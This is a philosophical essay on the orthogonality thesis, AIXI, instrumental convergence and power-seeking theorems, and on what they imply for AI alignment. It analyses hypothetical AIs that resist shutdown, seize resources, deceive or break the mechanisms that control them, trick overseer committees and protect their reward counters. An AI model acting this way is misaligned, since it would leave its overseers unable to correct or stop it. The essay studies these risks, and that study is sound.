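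The last condition is needed because of the phlogiston case. It isn't circular if the agent has a rule for translating its goal, because anyone can read the rule before the agent makes its discoveries. Without such a rule, the condition could seem to say only that goals which survive learning survive learning. An agent told to collect "phlogiston, or whatever accounts for most of what the old theory explained" meets the condition, while one told only to collect phlogiston may not. The condition therefore excludes goals because their instructions are incomplete, not because of their subject. It also means that an agent "keeps" its goal by keeping what the rule turns it into, which may differ from what the agent originally wanted.

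An agent must meet the representation and coherence conditions to have a usable goal even at a single moment. The other two conditions matter only over time, so a defender of the static reading could drop them.

The four conditions do not select for kindness, because a goal that meets them still meets them when it is reversed. Armstrong describes a similar way to create an AI with a new goal, which is to build an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to thwart one other agent. A further exclusion would make the thesis less worrying only if it allowed a benevolent goal but ruled out its reverse. Universalist moral internalism would do that if it were true, and no condition protects the thesis against it.

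Under this version of the thesis, a highly intelligent agent could have the goal but might not be as efficient as its rivals.

### How the counterexamples fare

The table shows how each kind of counterexample affects the four versions that people have defended or attacked. In the literal version, any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Unless otherwise noted, each verdict applies to a single moment, and "excluded" means the version doesn't cover such goals.

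| Counterexample | Literal version | Strong form | Weak form | Restricted thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish to be stupid | Refutes it over time | No effect | No effect | Excluded |
| A ranking too long to store | Refutes it | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A complex goal in a simple mind | Refutes it | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Circular preferences | Probably refute it | Excluded | Excluded | Probably an exception |
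| A goal about something that doesn't exist | Threatens it over time | Unsettled | No effect | No effect |
| Moral facts that move every mind | Would refute it | Would refute it | Would refute it | Would refute it |
| Reflection that must end in a new goal | Would refute it over time | Would refute it | No effect before the agent reflects | No effect before the agent reflects |
| Threats and bargains | Refute it over time, in some surroundings | No effect | No effect | No effect |
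| Values that shift together in trained models | No effect | Weak evidence against it | No effect | No effect |
| Evolution and competition | Threaten it over time | No effect unless the goal already has a cost | No effect | No effect |
| Goals that make thinking less efficient | No effect | Would refute it if the loss were large | No effect | No effect |

Circular preferences are the one case that the weak form handles better than Armstrong's restricted thesis. Arbital describes a goal as a function that scores outcomes, which rules out circular preferences because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Armstrong excludes goals that are too complex or that refer to the agent's intelligence, but these exclusions don't cover a preference cycle over three kinds of fruit.

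The strong form has the most unsettled cases because it makes a claim about difficulty, and nobody has measured how much harder it is for a highly capable mind to hold one final goal than another. The rows on moral facts and reflection are conditional because nobody has shown that such facts exist or that reflection must have the result described.

### If aliens paid for paperclips

The version of the thesis that survives these objections still needs positive support. The best-known argument for it is Arbital's thought experiment in which aliens pay for paperclips. The argument is that people could plan how to make paperclips if they were paid to, so an agent could do the same planning without being paid.

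Arbital connects this to Hume's observation that statements about what is don't by themselves yield statements about what ought to be. A person can work out that the sun is shining without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors, and can work out which plan leads to the most paperclips without deciding whether paperclips are worth having. On this view, a paperclip maximiser needs only answers to factual questions and machinery that carries out the plan predicted to lead to the most paperclips. Even when it rewrites its own code, it evaluates the new code only by how many paperclips that code would lead to, without considering whether the code is justified.

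The payment argument doesn't equally support the possibility of absurd minds, such as a brilliant engineer who believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Aliens could pay an engineer to *say* so without harming her work. Really believing it would spoil her calculations, but really wanting paperclips wouldn't. The payment argument therefore gives a reason to treat goals differently from beliefs, while the argument from the huge number of possible minds doesn't.

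The weak point of the paid engineer example is that she also brings curiosity, pride in her work and habits formed while caring about other people, and the payment only directs them. A maximiser that cares about nothing but its goal would have to replace each of these motives with a calculation. If investigating one idle question in 1,000 eventually saves a million hours of work, and each question takes an hour to investigate, the maximiser has an excellent reason to investigate idle questions, but it may be worse than the engineer at guessing which ones to pick.

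The argument supports the weak form well. It also makes the strong form plausible but can't establish it, because the strong form is precisely the claim that nothing is lost when the wages and the other motives disappear.

### AIXI and the machine that interprets it

AIXI, an agent defined by a formula, supports the thesis. It considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight. It rules out programs that conflict with what it has observed, then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm.

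The formula doesn't depend on what the reward is for. A designer could tie the reward to the number of paperclips or of happy people without changing anything else. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that replacing every reward *r* between 0 and 1 with 1 − *r* turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. Minimising reward is therefore as hard as maximising it.

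AIXI supports the weak form for agents with unlimited computing power, and for goals that somebody can measure and turn into a signal. It is weaker evidence about minds in general. As Heylighen observes, classical decision theory assumes from the start that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. AIXI inherits that assumption, so it shows that one can describe such an agent without contradiction, but not whether efficient minds can work that way.

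Michael Timothy Bennett's *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* disputes even the theoretical case. It argues that AIXI's performance depends on its universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs it considers. A program that takes ten lines on one machine might take a thousand on another, so the choice of machine determines which possibilities AIXI considers likely at the start. Bennett regards the machine as a kind of body, because it interprets everything AIXI does. He argues that every body is biased towards some goals, so intelligence, bodies and goals aren't independent. Bennett (2023) calls the mistake of assuming they are "computational dualism", with software and hardware in place of mind and matter.

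The mathematics behind the point about AIXI is solid. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting beliefs that can make AIXI stick to any policy a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. Suppose AIXI starts with odds of 10 to 1 that it lives in a world where departing from this policy brings zero reward for ever. While AIXI follows the policy, that world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so its observations never change the odds. Departing can then be worth at most 1/11 on a scale from 0 to 1. If AIXI expects more than that from doing nothing, it does nothing.

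AIXI can do worse than chance this way. If the policy predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter prove that a bad choice of machine can bring AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a standard measure of intelligence. That measure averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, and it also depends on a choice of machine. With a bad choice, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

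But a bad machine makes AIXI perform badly whatever its goal, whether that is making paperclips or helping people. To refute the weak form, Bennett would need a goal that an agent would pursue badly with every machine. His own argument suggests the opposite, since he says that every policy can be optimal with the right body. A defender who wants a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser can therefore choose its body as well as its goal.

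A biased body does not refute the strong form either. A robot on wheels is just as bad at getting upstairs when it is paid to go as when it wants to be there, so the bias is part of the difficulty of reaching that goal with that body. The bias would count against the strong form only if the robot climbed worse when it wanted to be upstairs than when it was paid to go.

Bennett's objection does damage the use of AIXI as proof that there is one objective scale of intelligence, with AIXI at the top. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They discuss a partial remedy, an agent that explores more and whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible on any machine. However, this agent must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

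Christiano's objection that we can't learn anything about efficiency from unlimited agents also applies to AIXI. He asks whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent is allowed to be a very dumb search on an enormous computer. Such a search works for any goal because it tries every plan and keeps the one with the highest score. But with ten options at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 plans, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. A real agent needs shortcuts, and we can't infer from AIXI that equally good shortcuts exist for every goal. If "can exist" means that the agent must fit into the physical universe, Christiano thinks only efficient agents count.

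Armstrong tries to argue from the ideal agent to a physical one. He imagines giving something like AIXI, which is itself impossible, the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve its goal there. If it succeeded, the resulting AI would be a possible agent.

The argument supports the weak form only for someone who already expects the designer to succeed. Of all the machines that could fit into a given factory, one must be best at serving a given goal, but even that one may serve it poorly. The machine might also serve the goal without having it, as a cow produces milk for a farmer while wanting only grass.

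### Asking a superintelligence for advice

Another of Armstrong's arguments doesn't need an impossible designer. He defines an Oracle as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a certain policy would lead to. If an Oracle were connected to a human-level AI with some goal, that AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and pick the best one. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. So anyone who thinks no superintelligence could have the goal must think either that nobody could build an Oracle or that no human-level AI could have the goal.

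This leaves a gap, because an adviser can only judge the plans it hears about. A mediocre chess player could play perfectly by asking for the result of every legal move, since there are only about 30. A mediocre engineer who asked about every design she thought of would still miss the best ones, because she would never think of them. But she could ask for the best design one character at a time, starting with "What is the first character of the design that would lead to the most paperclips?" A design 1,000 characters long would take 1,000 questions, each with a factual answer.

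Instead of claiming that Oracles are impossible, a believer in moral convergence could make the less strange-sounding claim that a superintelligence might be able to answer every question and still lie to anyone with an evil purpose. Armstrong would reply that any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, and that it would be odd if only agents with certain goals could do this. That is a persuasive argument about ability, but a less persuasive one about whether an Oracle would be willing to share its predictions. Its willingness depends on what it wants, and the believer in convergence thinks every superintelligence wants much the same things.

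The argument supports the weak form and is the best reason to extend Armstrong's weaker thesis to superintelligences that people could build. It gives little support to the strong form, because if each answer takes a second, the pair will lose to a single mind that makes a thousand good decisions in that time.

Armstrong describes a variant in which a committee of human-level AIs checks everything a superintelligence does and makes it serve the committee's goal. He accepts that this works only for moderately superhuman systems, since a clever enough one could trick or seduce any committee.

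### Turning means into ends

People's instrumental goals vary much more than their final goals. People fill in forms, walk dogs, assemble cars, bomb villages and put sharks into tanks, often only for the money or because someone is threatening them. Armstrong argues that an AI could have any of these as its final goal. His design combines the person making the threat and the person being threatened in a single AI. One part measures progress towards a goal and punishes failure, and the other is a capable planner whose overriding goal is to avoid punishment. The first part needn't be intelligent, provided it can detect whether the work is getting done.

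That last condition limits the argument to goals that a simple mechanism can measure. The planner's final goal is also still to avoid punishment, so it has a reason to deceive or break the mechanism. Armstrong suggests that a planner at all like a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. Most employees, however, don't come to value their employer's profits for their own sake.

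The argument fits his weaker thesis about human-level AIs, which a fairly simple mechanism might keep under control. He also has a more direct argument for AIs at that level. If any human has ever had a certain goal, however bizarre, people who could copy a human mind into a computer could build an AI with that goal. Human goals include those of saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. Neither argument applies far above human ability, because a much cleverer planner would have little to fear from a simple gunman.

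### Is what remains trivial?

Geraschenko worries that people defend a "true-but-useless" version of the thesis but use a "useful-but-implausible" one, perhaps without noticing the switch. Cooper also complains of this switch, and adds that the claim Bostrom and Armstrong defend is so weak that it has almost no practical relevance.

One can check a goal against the four conditions without first knowing whether any intelligent agent could have it, so the conditions don't make the thesis true by definition. They also partly meet Geraschenko's request to stop celebrating the size of the space of goals and start narrowing it down. He expects theorems to show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. A theorem that ruled out a goal meeting all four conditions would refute this version of the thesis.

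Armstrong anticipated the charge too. He grants that someone who rejects moral realism may find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but says the opposite view is surprisingly common, and gives Kornai as an example. In an earlier draft, he wrote that his paper would succeed if it forced people to argue for their assumption that clever AIs will work out the right morality. The repaired thesis isn't empty, because it still contradicts the convergence thesis, which some people hold.

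To show how much a denier takes on, Armstrong lists the consequences. For some goal, no efficient agent could exist in the real world. A being with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to design one, no pattern of rewards could train one, and no environment could cause one to evolve. If the claim concerns superintelligences that people build, the denier must accept that:

1. an agent with the goal may be able to build a superintelligence, but never one that shares the goal, although such a superintelligence is possible;
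2. the goal can't arise by accident, and errors don't much widen the range of goals that do arise;
3. nobody can build an Oracle or a general-purpose planner, or redirect a superintelligence's planning;
4. a superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful they are;
5. people can write a program that does certain things if it will keep running afterwards, but not one that does the same things if they will then switch it off;
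6. an AI will always come to care about the real world for its own sake; and
7. no trick that anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

The fifth item comes from a scheme for exploiting a moral AI, which Armstrong supposes would serve almost any goal for a day in return for a large enough reward. Its makers could switch it off before giving the reward and start a fresh copy the next morning. The sixth comes from the idea of an AI that cares only about a fictional world, such as a game, and gives advice about the real world in exchange for favours in the fictional one.

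Some of these items are harder to accept than others. A denier can accept the fifth, because a superintelligence might well guess that its makers wouldn't pay. A denier also needn't think, as Armstrong says they must, that a rich and highly motivated human society couldn't achieve the goal. They can hold that people would make paperclips for money, but that no highly intelligent being could want paperclips for their own sake. The claims about design and training do follow from denying the thesis, and they are the hard ones to accept. They count against a denier only for goals that meet the four conditions.

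Cooper's point that goals could cluster without any law forcing them to applies to the whole list. So although the repaired thesis contradicts the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, it gives no reason to think bad goals are likely.

Writers sometimes state a stronger version of the thesis than they need. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that AI systems need something besides intelligence to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. It says that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals, which is close to the literal thesis, and the literal thesis is false. But its argument requires only that a highly intelligent system can have a catastrophic goal, and the repaired version is enough to establish that. Tarsney, who reads the thesis more modestly, claims only this much.

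## What alignment arguments still follow?

AI alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have. Arbital treats the orthogonality thesis as a key premise for two claims about alignment. The first is that people could build a nice AI, and the second is that they could try and fail, in which case the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead".

The surviving version of the thesis supports the claim that a nice AI is possible, provided somebody can describe niceness coherently enough for an agent to represent it and re-express it as the agent learns. It also allows an equally intelligent agent to want the reverse, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. Bostrom concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, humility and concern for others.

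The thesis implies only that a failed attempt at alignment needn't correct itself, however intelligent the AI is. Suppose developers want an AI that keeps people safe, but they produce one that only wants people to say they feel safe. This AI could be brilliant, understand exactly what its developers meant, and still not change its goal. If the developers had also given it a working rule to ask them about doubtful cases, it might find the mistake and correct it. But the correction would come from the rule and not from the AI's intelligence, so developers who want a failed attempt to correct itself must design the AI to do that.

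### Can people build both kinds?

These claims are about possible agents, but developers need to know about agents that people can build. Draft notes at the end of the Arbital article add two claims about methods. *Implementation dependence* is the claim that the methods people could use to develop AI are varied enough to produce both aligned and misaligned systems. *Value loadability* is the claim that at least one feasible method lets developers choose an advanced AI's goal.

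Implementation dependence could be true even if value loadability were false. This would be the case if only three methods of building an AI worked, and one always produced an AI devoted to human welfare, another a paperclip maximiser, and the third an AI obsessed with chess. The AI's goals would depend on the method used, but nobody could build an AI that wanted to protect coral reefs.

Implementation dependence and value loadability both go beyond the orthogonality thesis, because an agent can be possible even if humans cannot build it. Value loadability is the stronger claim. If a method lets developers choose any goal, and they can describe a safe one, the same method can produce both aligned and misaligned systems.

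Arbital's notes call implementation dependence the core of the argument that work on alignment is both necessary and possible. The work is necessary only if some feasible methods produce misaligned systems, and possible only if some produce aligned ones. Today's language models provide good evidence for implementation dependence, at least in their behavior, since a little fine-tuning can make a well-behaved model behave badly. There is less evidence for value loadability, because a developer who rewards a robot for putting paperclips in red bins may get a robot that wants red containers.

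The notes also describe *pragmatic inevitability*, the claim that almost all feasible methods lead to an AI that behaves as if it were pursuing one particular goal, such as its own survival. They suggest that implementation dependence rules out scenarios that rely on this claim, but the two are compatible. Suppose there are 1,000 feasible methods, of which 990 produce AIs that pursue only their own survival, five produce benevolent AIs and five produce paperclip maximisers. Developers who knew about the five benevolent methods could use them, but developers who chose the cheapest method would probably get an AI that pursued only its own survival. We therefore can't infer from implementation dependence what people are likely to build.

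### From possible to probable

The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that misaligned AI is likely, that an AI's goals are a random draw from all possible goals, or that alignment is extremely hard. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper calls the move from the modest thesis to claims like these a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes an appealing but hard-to-defend claim and retreats to an easily defended one when challenged.

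Cooper gives several examples. David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and others call an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary", citing Bostrom, in a paper that compares the value of preparing emergency foods with that of AI safety work. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill says that in the scenario he associates with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why anyone should expect to hit the target without a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space.

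The paper on emergency foods is the clearest case, because Bostrom's article doesn't argue that an AI's goals are arbitrary. MacAskill might have had further reasons for his claim. The answer to Miles's question is that developers aren't choosing at random. If a dartboard with an inner bullseye 12.7 millimetres across hangs on a wall three metres wide and two and a half metres high, a random point on the wall has about a one in 59,000 chance of being in the bullseye. A good player does far better because she is aiming. Miles could reply that nobody yet knows how to aim an AI well, but that is a claim about training, and the size of the space of goals doesn't establish it.

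Critics of the thesis can make a similar mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. But the scenario requires only one highly intelligent paperclip maximiser, even if intelligence and values are closely linked in other minds.

In the discussion of Cooper's post, Steven Byrnes replied that the motte is the orthogonality thesis itself, and that people who think alignment is hard need other arguments. He mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and inner misalignment, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded. He agreed that "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a bad argument, but he thought Cooper overstated how popular it was among experts. Cooper answered that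 the worry was about non-experts, who decide where to donate and which careers to pursue. One reader then admitted having believed that the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned.

Byrnes also separated two questions about the 2^8,000,000 possible programs one megabyte long: what goals are typical among the intelligent ones, and what goals are typical among the ones people will actually write. He expected little or no relationship between intelligence and goals in the first group. He was pessimistic about AI, but he thought programmers were much less likely to end up with a random goal.

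Commenters also debated an argument that Yudkowsky had made to the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky combined the orthogonality thesis with two other claims, that AIs with very different goals would have reasons to harm people, and that AIs might gain abilities very quickly. He concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to solve. One commenter objected that this shows only that AIs won't *necessarily* be aligned. The commenter added that cars could in principle be given any goals too, but we can infer almost nothing from that about the cars people will make. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had immediately added that there were further reasons why the problem might be hard.

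Several defenders said that the thesis and the claim about reasons to harm people together imply that AI is misaligned "by default". One meant that a random AI would probably be misaligned, and another meant that AI would probably be misaligned unless developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. The second claim is much more worrying, but evidence about random programs doesn't support it, because developers choose what to train their systems to do even without such an effort.

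### The whole argument

An argument from the orthogonality thesis to catastrophe needs at least these premises:

1. **Orthogonality.** A highly intelligent agent could have, and keep, a final goal that conflicts with human welfare.
2. **Development.** People will build highly capable AI agents.
3. **Training.** The methods people use will give at least one of these agents such a goal, and its developers won't notice in time.
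4. **Usefulness.** Power over people would help the agent achieve its goal.
5. **Pursuit.** The agent will seek that power, and nothing else it cares about will stop it.
6. **Capability.** It will be able to succeed.
7. **Failure of correction.** Neither people, nor other AIs, nor the agent itself will put things right before the damage is permanent.
8. **Harm.** The result will be a catastrophe for humanity.

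The orthogonality thesis supplies only the first premise, though it also blocks one objection to the premises about training and correction, since nobody can assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI will adopt good goals by itself. Tarsney gives the thesis a similarly limited role. He combines it with the claim that alignment is difficult, and concludes only that developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deploying an AI that they have removed an undesirable tendency. He isn't sure how much weight to give the overall argument, partly because alignment might not be hard.

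The training premise is easier to satisfy because it requires only one dangerous agent. If each of 100 projects independently had a 1% chance of producing such an agent, the chance that at least one would appear would be about 63%. But the projects might share methods and mistakes, so their chances may not be independent. And one dangerous agent among 100 is much less likely to succeed if the other 99 help people stop it.

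### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The premise about usefulness comes from *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's claim that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney suggests that many, perhaps all, of these are forms of power. Instrumental convergence differs from the convergence thesis, which is about what agents want for its own sake.

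Together, orthogonality and instrumental convergence imply that a goal can be dangerous without being hostile. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching it off, because both would let it calculate more digits. Bostrom thinks such an AI could cooperate with people as long as cooperation led to more digits, then turn against them as soon as it expected to calculate more without them.

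Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to recheck its count. If each check cuts the chance of an undetected mistake by 90%, ten checks turn a chance of one in 100 into one in a trillion. An eleventh check would still help slightly, so the AI has a reason to continue unless it has a better use for the resources.

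Bostrom cautions that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile, especially for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has equally powerful competitors. He adds that intelligence isn't always worth having either. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

### How much power would an AI seek?

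The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's definition treats two separate claims as one: that certain things would help agents achieve their goals, and that agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument that this leads to catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

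The bank example shows why the paperclip maximiser is a special case. It cares only about paperclips, so if disempowering humanity would lead to even one more paperclip, it has no reason to hold back. An AI with several goals might have such a reason, depending on how much it cares about each. Suppose an AI considers disempowering humanity as bad as losing a million paperclips. It will leave people alone if seizing power would gain it 1,000 paperclips, but not if it would gain a billion. Thorstad calls the second situation "rapid swamping". He contrasts it with an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but hardly a threat to humanity.

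The question is then whether training would produce AIs whose goals are wrong enough to be catastrophic. Thorstad discusses two ways training can go wrong. In reward mis-specification, developers reward the wrong thing. One program rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. A program trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

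Thorstad replies that these are simple systems, and that more capable ones understand what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run trials. When Thorstad proposed this to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model refused and explained why it would be wrong.

The model's answer shows that a model can interpret an instruction sensibly, which weakens the worry that a superintelligence would take every order literally. But it is poor evidence about what the model would do with real power, since the same model recommended violence after fine-tuning on insecure code. An agent could understand why an act is wrong and do it anyway, but Thorstad can fairly ask for evidence that training will produce such an agent.

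An AI might also have the wrong long-term goal but refuse to pursue it by drastic means. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety gained from shaping an AI's motives will depend on the AI rejecting opportunities to go rogue, even if its long-term goals differ from people's. These motives needn't resemble human ones, but they have to work whenever the AI has a real opportunity. If an AI had 10,000 opportunities and rejected each with 99.9% reliability, it would probably still take about ten of them.

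### Can a theorem show that AIs will seek power?

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals lead agents to seek power. The best-known theorems are by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and a simplified case shows how they work. An agent can let people switch it off, or it can enter a room with two places and stay for ever in whichever it prefers. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent, in some order. Its favourite outcome is in the room in four of the six possible orders. If the room had 99 places, the favourite would be there in 99% of orders. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. They conjecture that agents with long time horizons would therefore tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

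Thorstad replies by replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two places, 98% of the possible rankings of these states put the agent's favourite state in Dreamland. If the theorem predicts what agents will do, developers can make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

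Thorstad also objects that the theorem counts goals an agent might have had, when the agent's behaviour depends on the goal it does have. He would help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. If his values for the two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes creates many more ways to assign his values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

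This is Cooper's objection in mathematical form. The theorem shows that a certain kind of behaviour is best for most goals on a list, but to predict what an AI will do, we also need to know which goals on the list training is likely to produce. Tarsney uses a randomly generated goal to represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants. That is a good way to define instrumental convergence, but developers know something about how they trained their systems.

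Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) proved an earlier theorem about an agent that can move resources between regions of the universe. If the agent could lose at most 10 points by stripping the region where people live and gain 12 by using the resources elsewhere, leaving people alone isn't its best plan. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that the designers decide how much the agent cares about each region. If they made people's region ten times as important, the agent could lose up to 100 points there and would have reason to move resources in instead of out.

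Thorstad says it would be "a simple matter" to give people's region a large weight. That is true in the model, where someone can simply type in the weight. In a trained AI, developers would have to instil concern for that region through examples and rewards. His proposed fix therefore requires value loadability, at least for this one value, and much of the disagreement over the difficulty of alignment is about whether developers have it.

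Defenders of instrumental convergence have also become more modest about what it can predict. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues from premises about persistence to try to avoid assumptions about how likely different goals are. But it concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", meaning that an agent can have a reason to avoid human control that is too weak to affect what it does.

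Tarsney finds another limit, which is that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose one option lets an agent bring about outcome A or B, and another lets it bring about C or D. Without knowing what the agent wants, we can't predict which it will choose. But if a third option lets it bring about any of the four, that option is at least as good as the others whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The capability premise thus bears on whether an AI would seek power as well as whether it would succeed.

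### What if the thesis is false?

The orthogonality thesis supports the claim that a nice AI is possible as well as the claim that a dangerous one is, so whether its failure would be good news for people who worry about AI depends on which goals turned out to be impossible. In his comments under the Arbital article, Christiano, who thought human values were more likely to be ruled out as a goal than paperclips, expected most plausible failures to be bad news.

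Human values are complicated, they concern the outside world, and developers find it hard to check whether an AI is serving them. Each of the failures he considered plausible would make at least one of these features a disadvantage. The table compares these failures with the moral realist's hope that all intelligent agents will come to act morally. The possibilities in the last two rows would refute only the strong form of the thesis, unless the disadvantage were overwhelming.

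| What might turn out to be true | Could a powerful AI care about people? | Could a powerful AI still be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Every highly intelligent agent acts morally | Yes, if morality requires it | Yes, if it is less intelligent or if morality doesn't favour people |
| Powerful agents can only keep goals about their own sensory input | No, at least not for its own sake | Yes |
| Agents that only want to spread their influence have a large advantage | Yes, but it would tend to lose | Yes |
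| Complicated goals make agents much less efficient | Yes, but it would tend to lose | Yes |

If powerful agents could keep only goals about their own sensory input, neither a paperclip maximiser nor an AI that cared about people would be possible. People would be no safer, because an AI whose goal was a high reading on its reward counter would have a reason to protect the counter from anyone who might lower the reading. Developers would have to rely on keeping the AI weak or keeping control of the counter.

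Not every failure of the orthogonality thesis would be a disaster. Christiano guessed that if having human values made an AI 5% less efficient, the overall loss might be tenths of a percent, and that even a little international coordination might prevent that loss.

Someone who doubts the thesis therefore has to ask what they think is true instead. Suppose a person gives the thesis an 80% chance of being true. They give a 5% chance to the outcome the moral realist hopes for, in which all highly intelligent agents act morally, and a 15% chance to one in which no powerful agent can keep a human-friendly goal. In the second outcome, nobody can build a powerful AI that cares about people. Because this person thinks the second outcome is more likely than the first, their doubt about the thesis is a reason to worry more about alignment. A moral realist could reverse the proportions, but would need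 grounds for thinking that the goals such agents cannot have are the bad ones.
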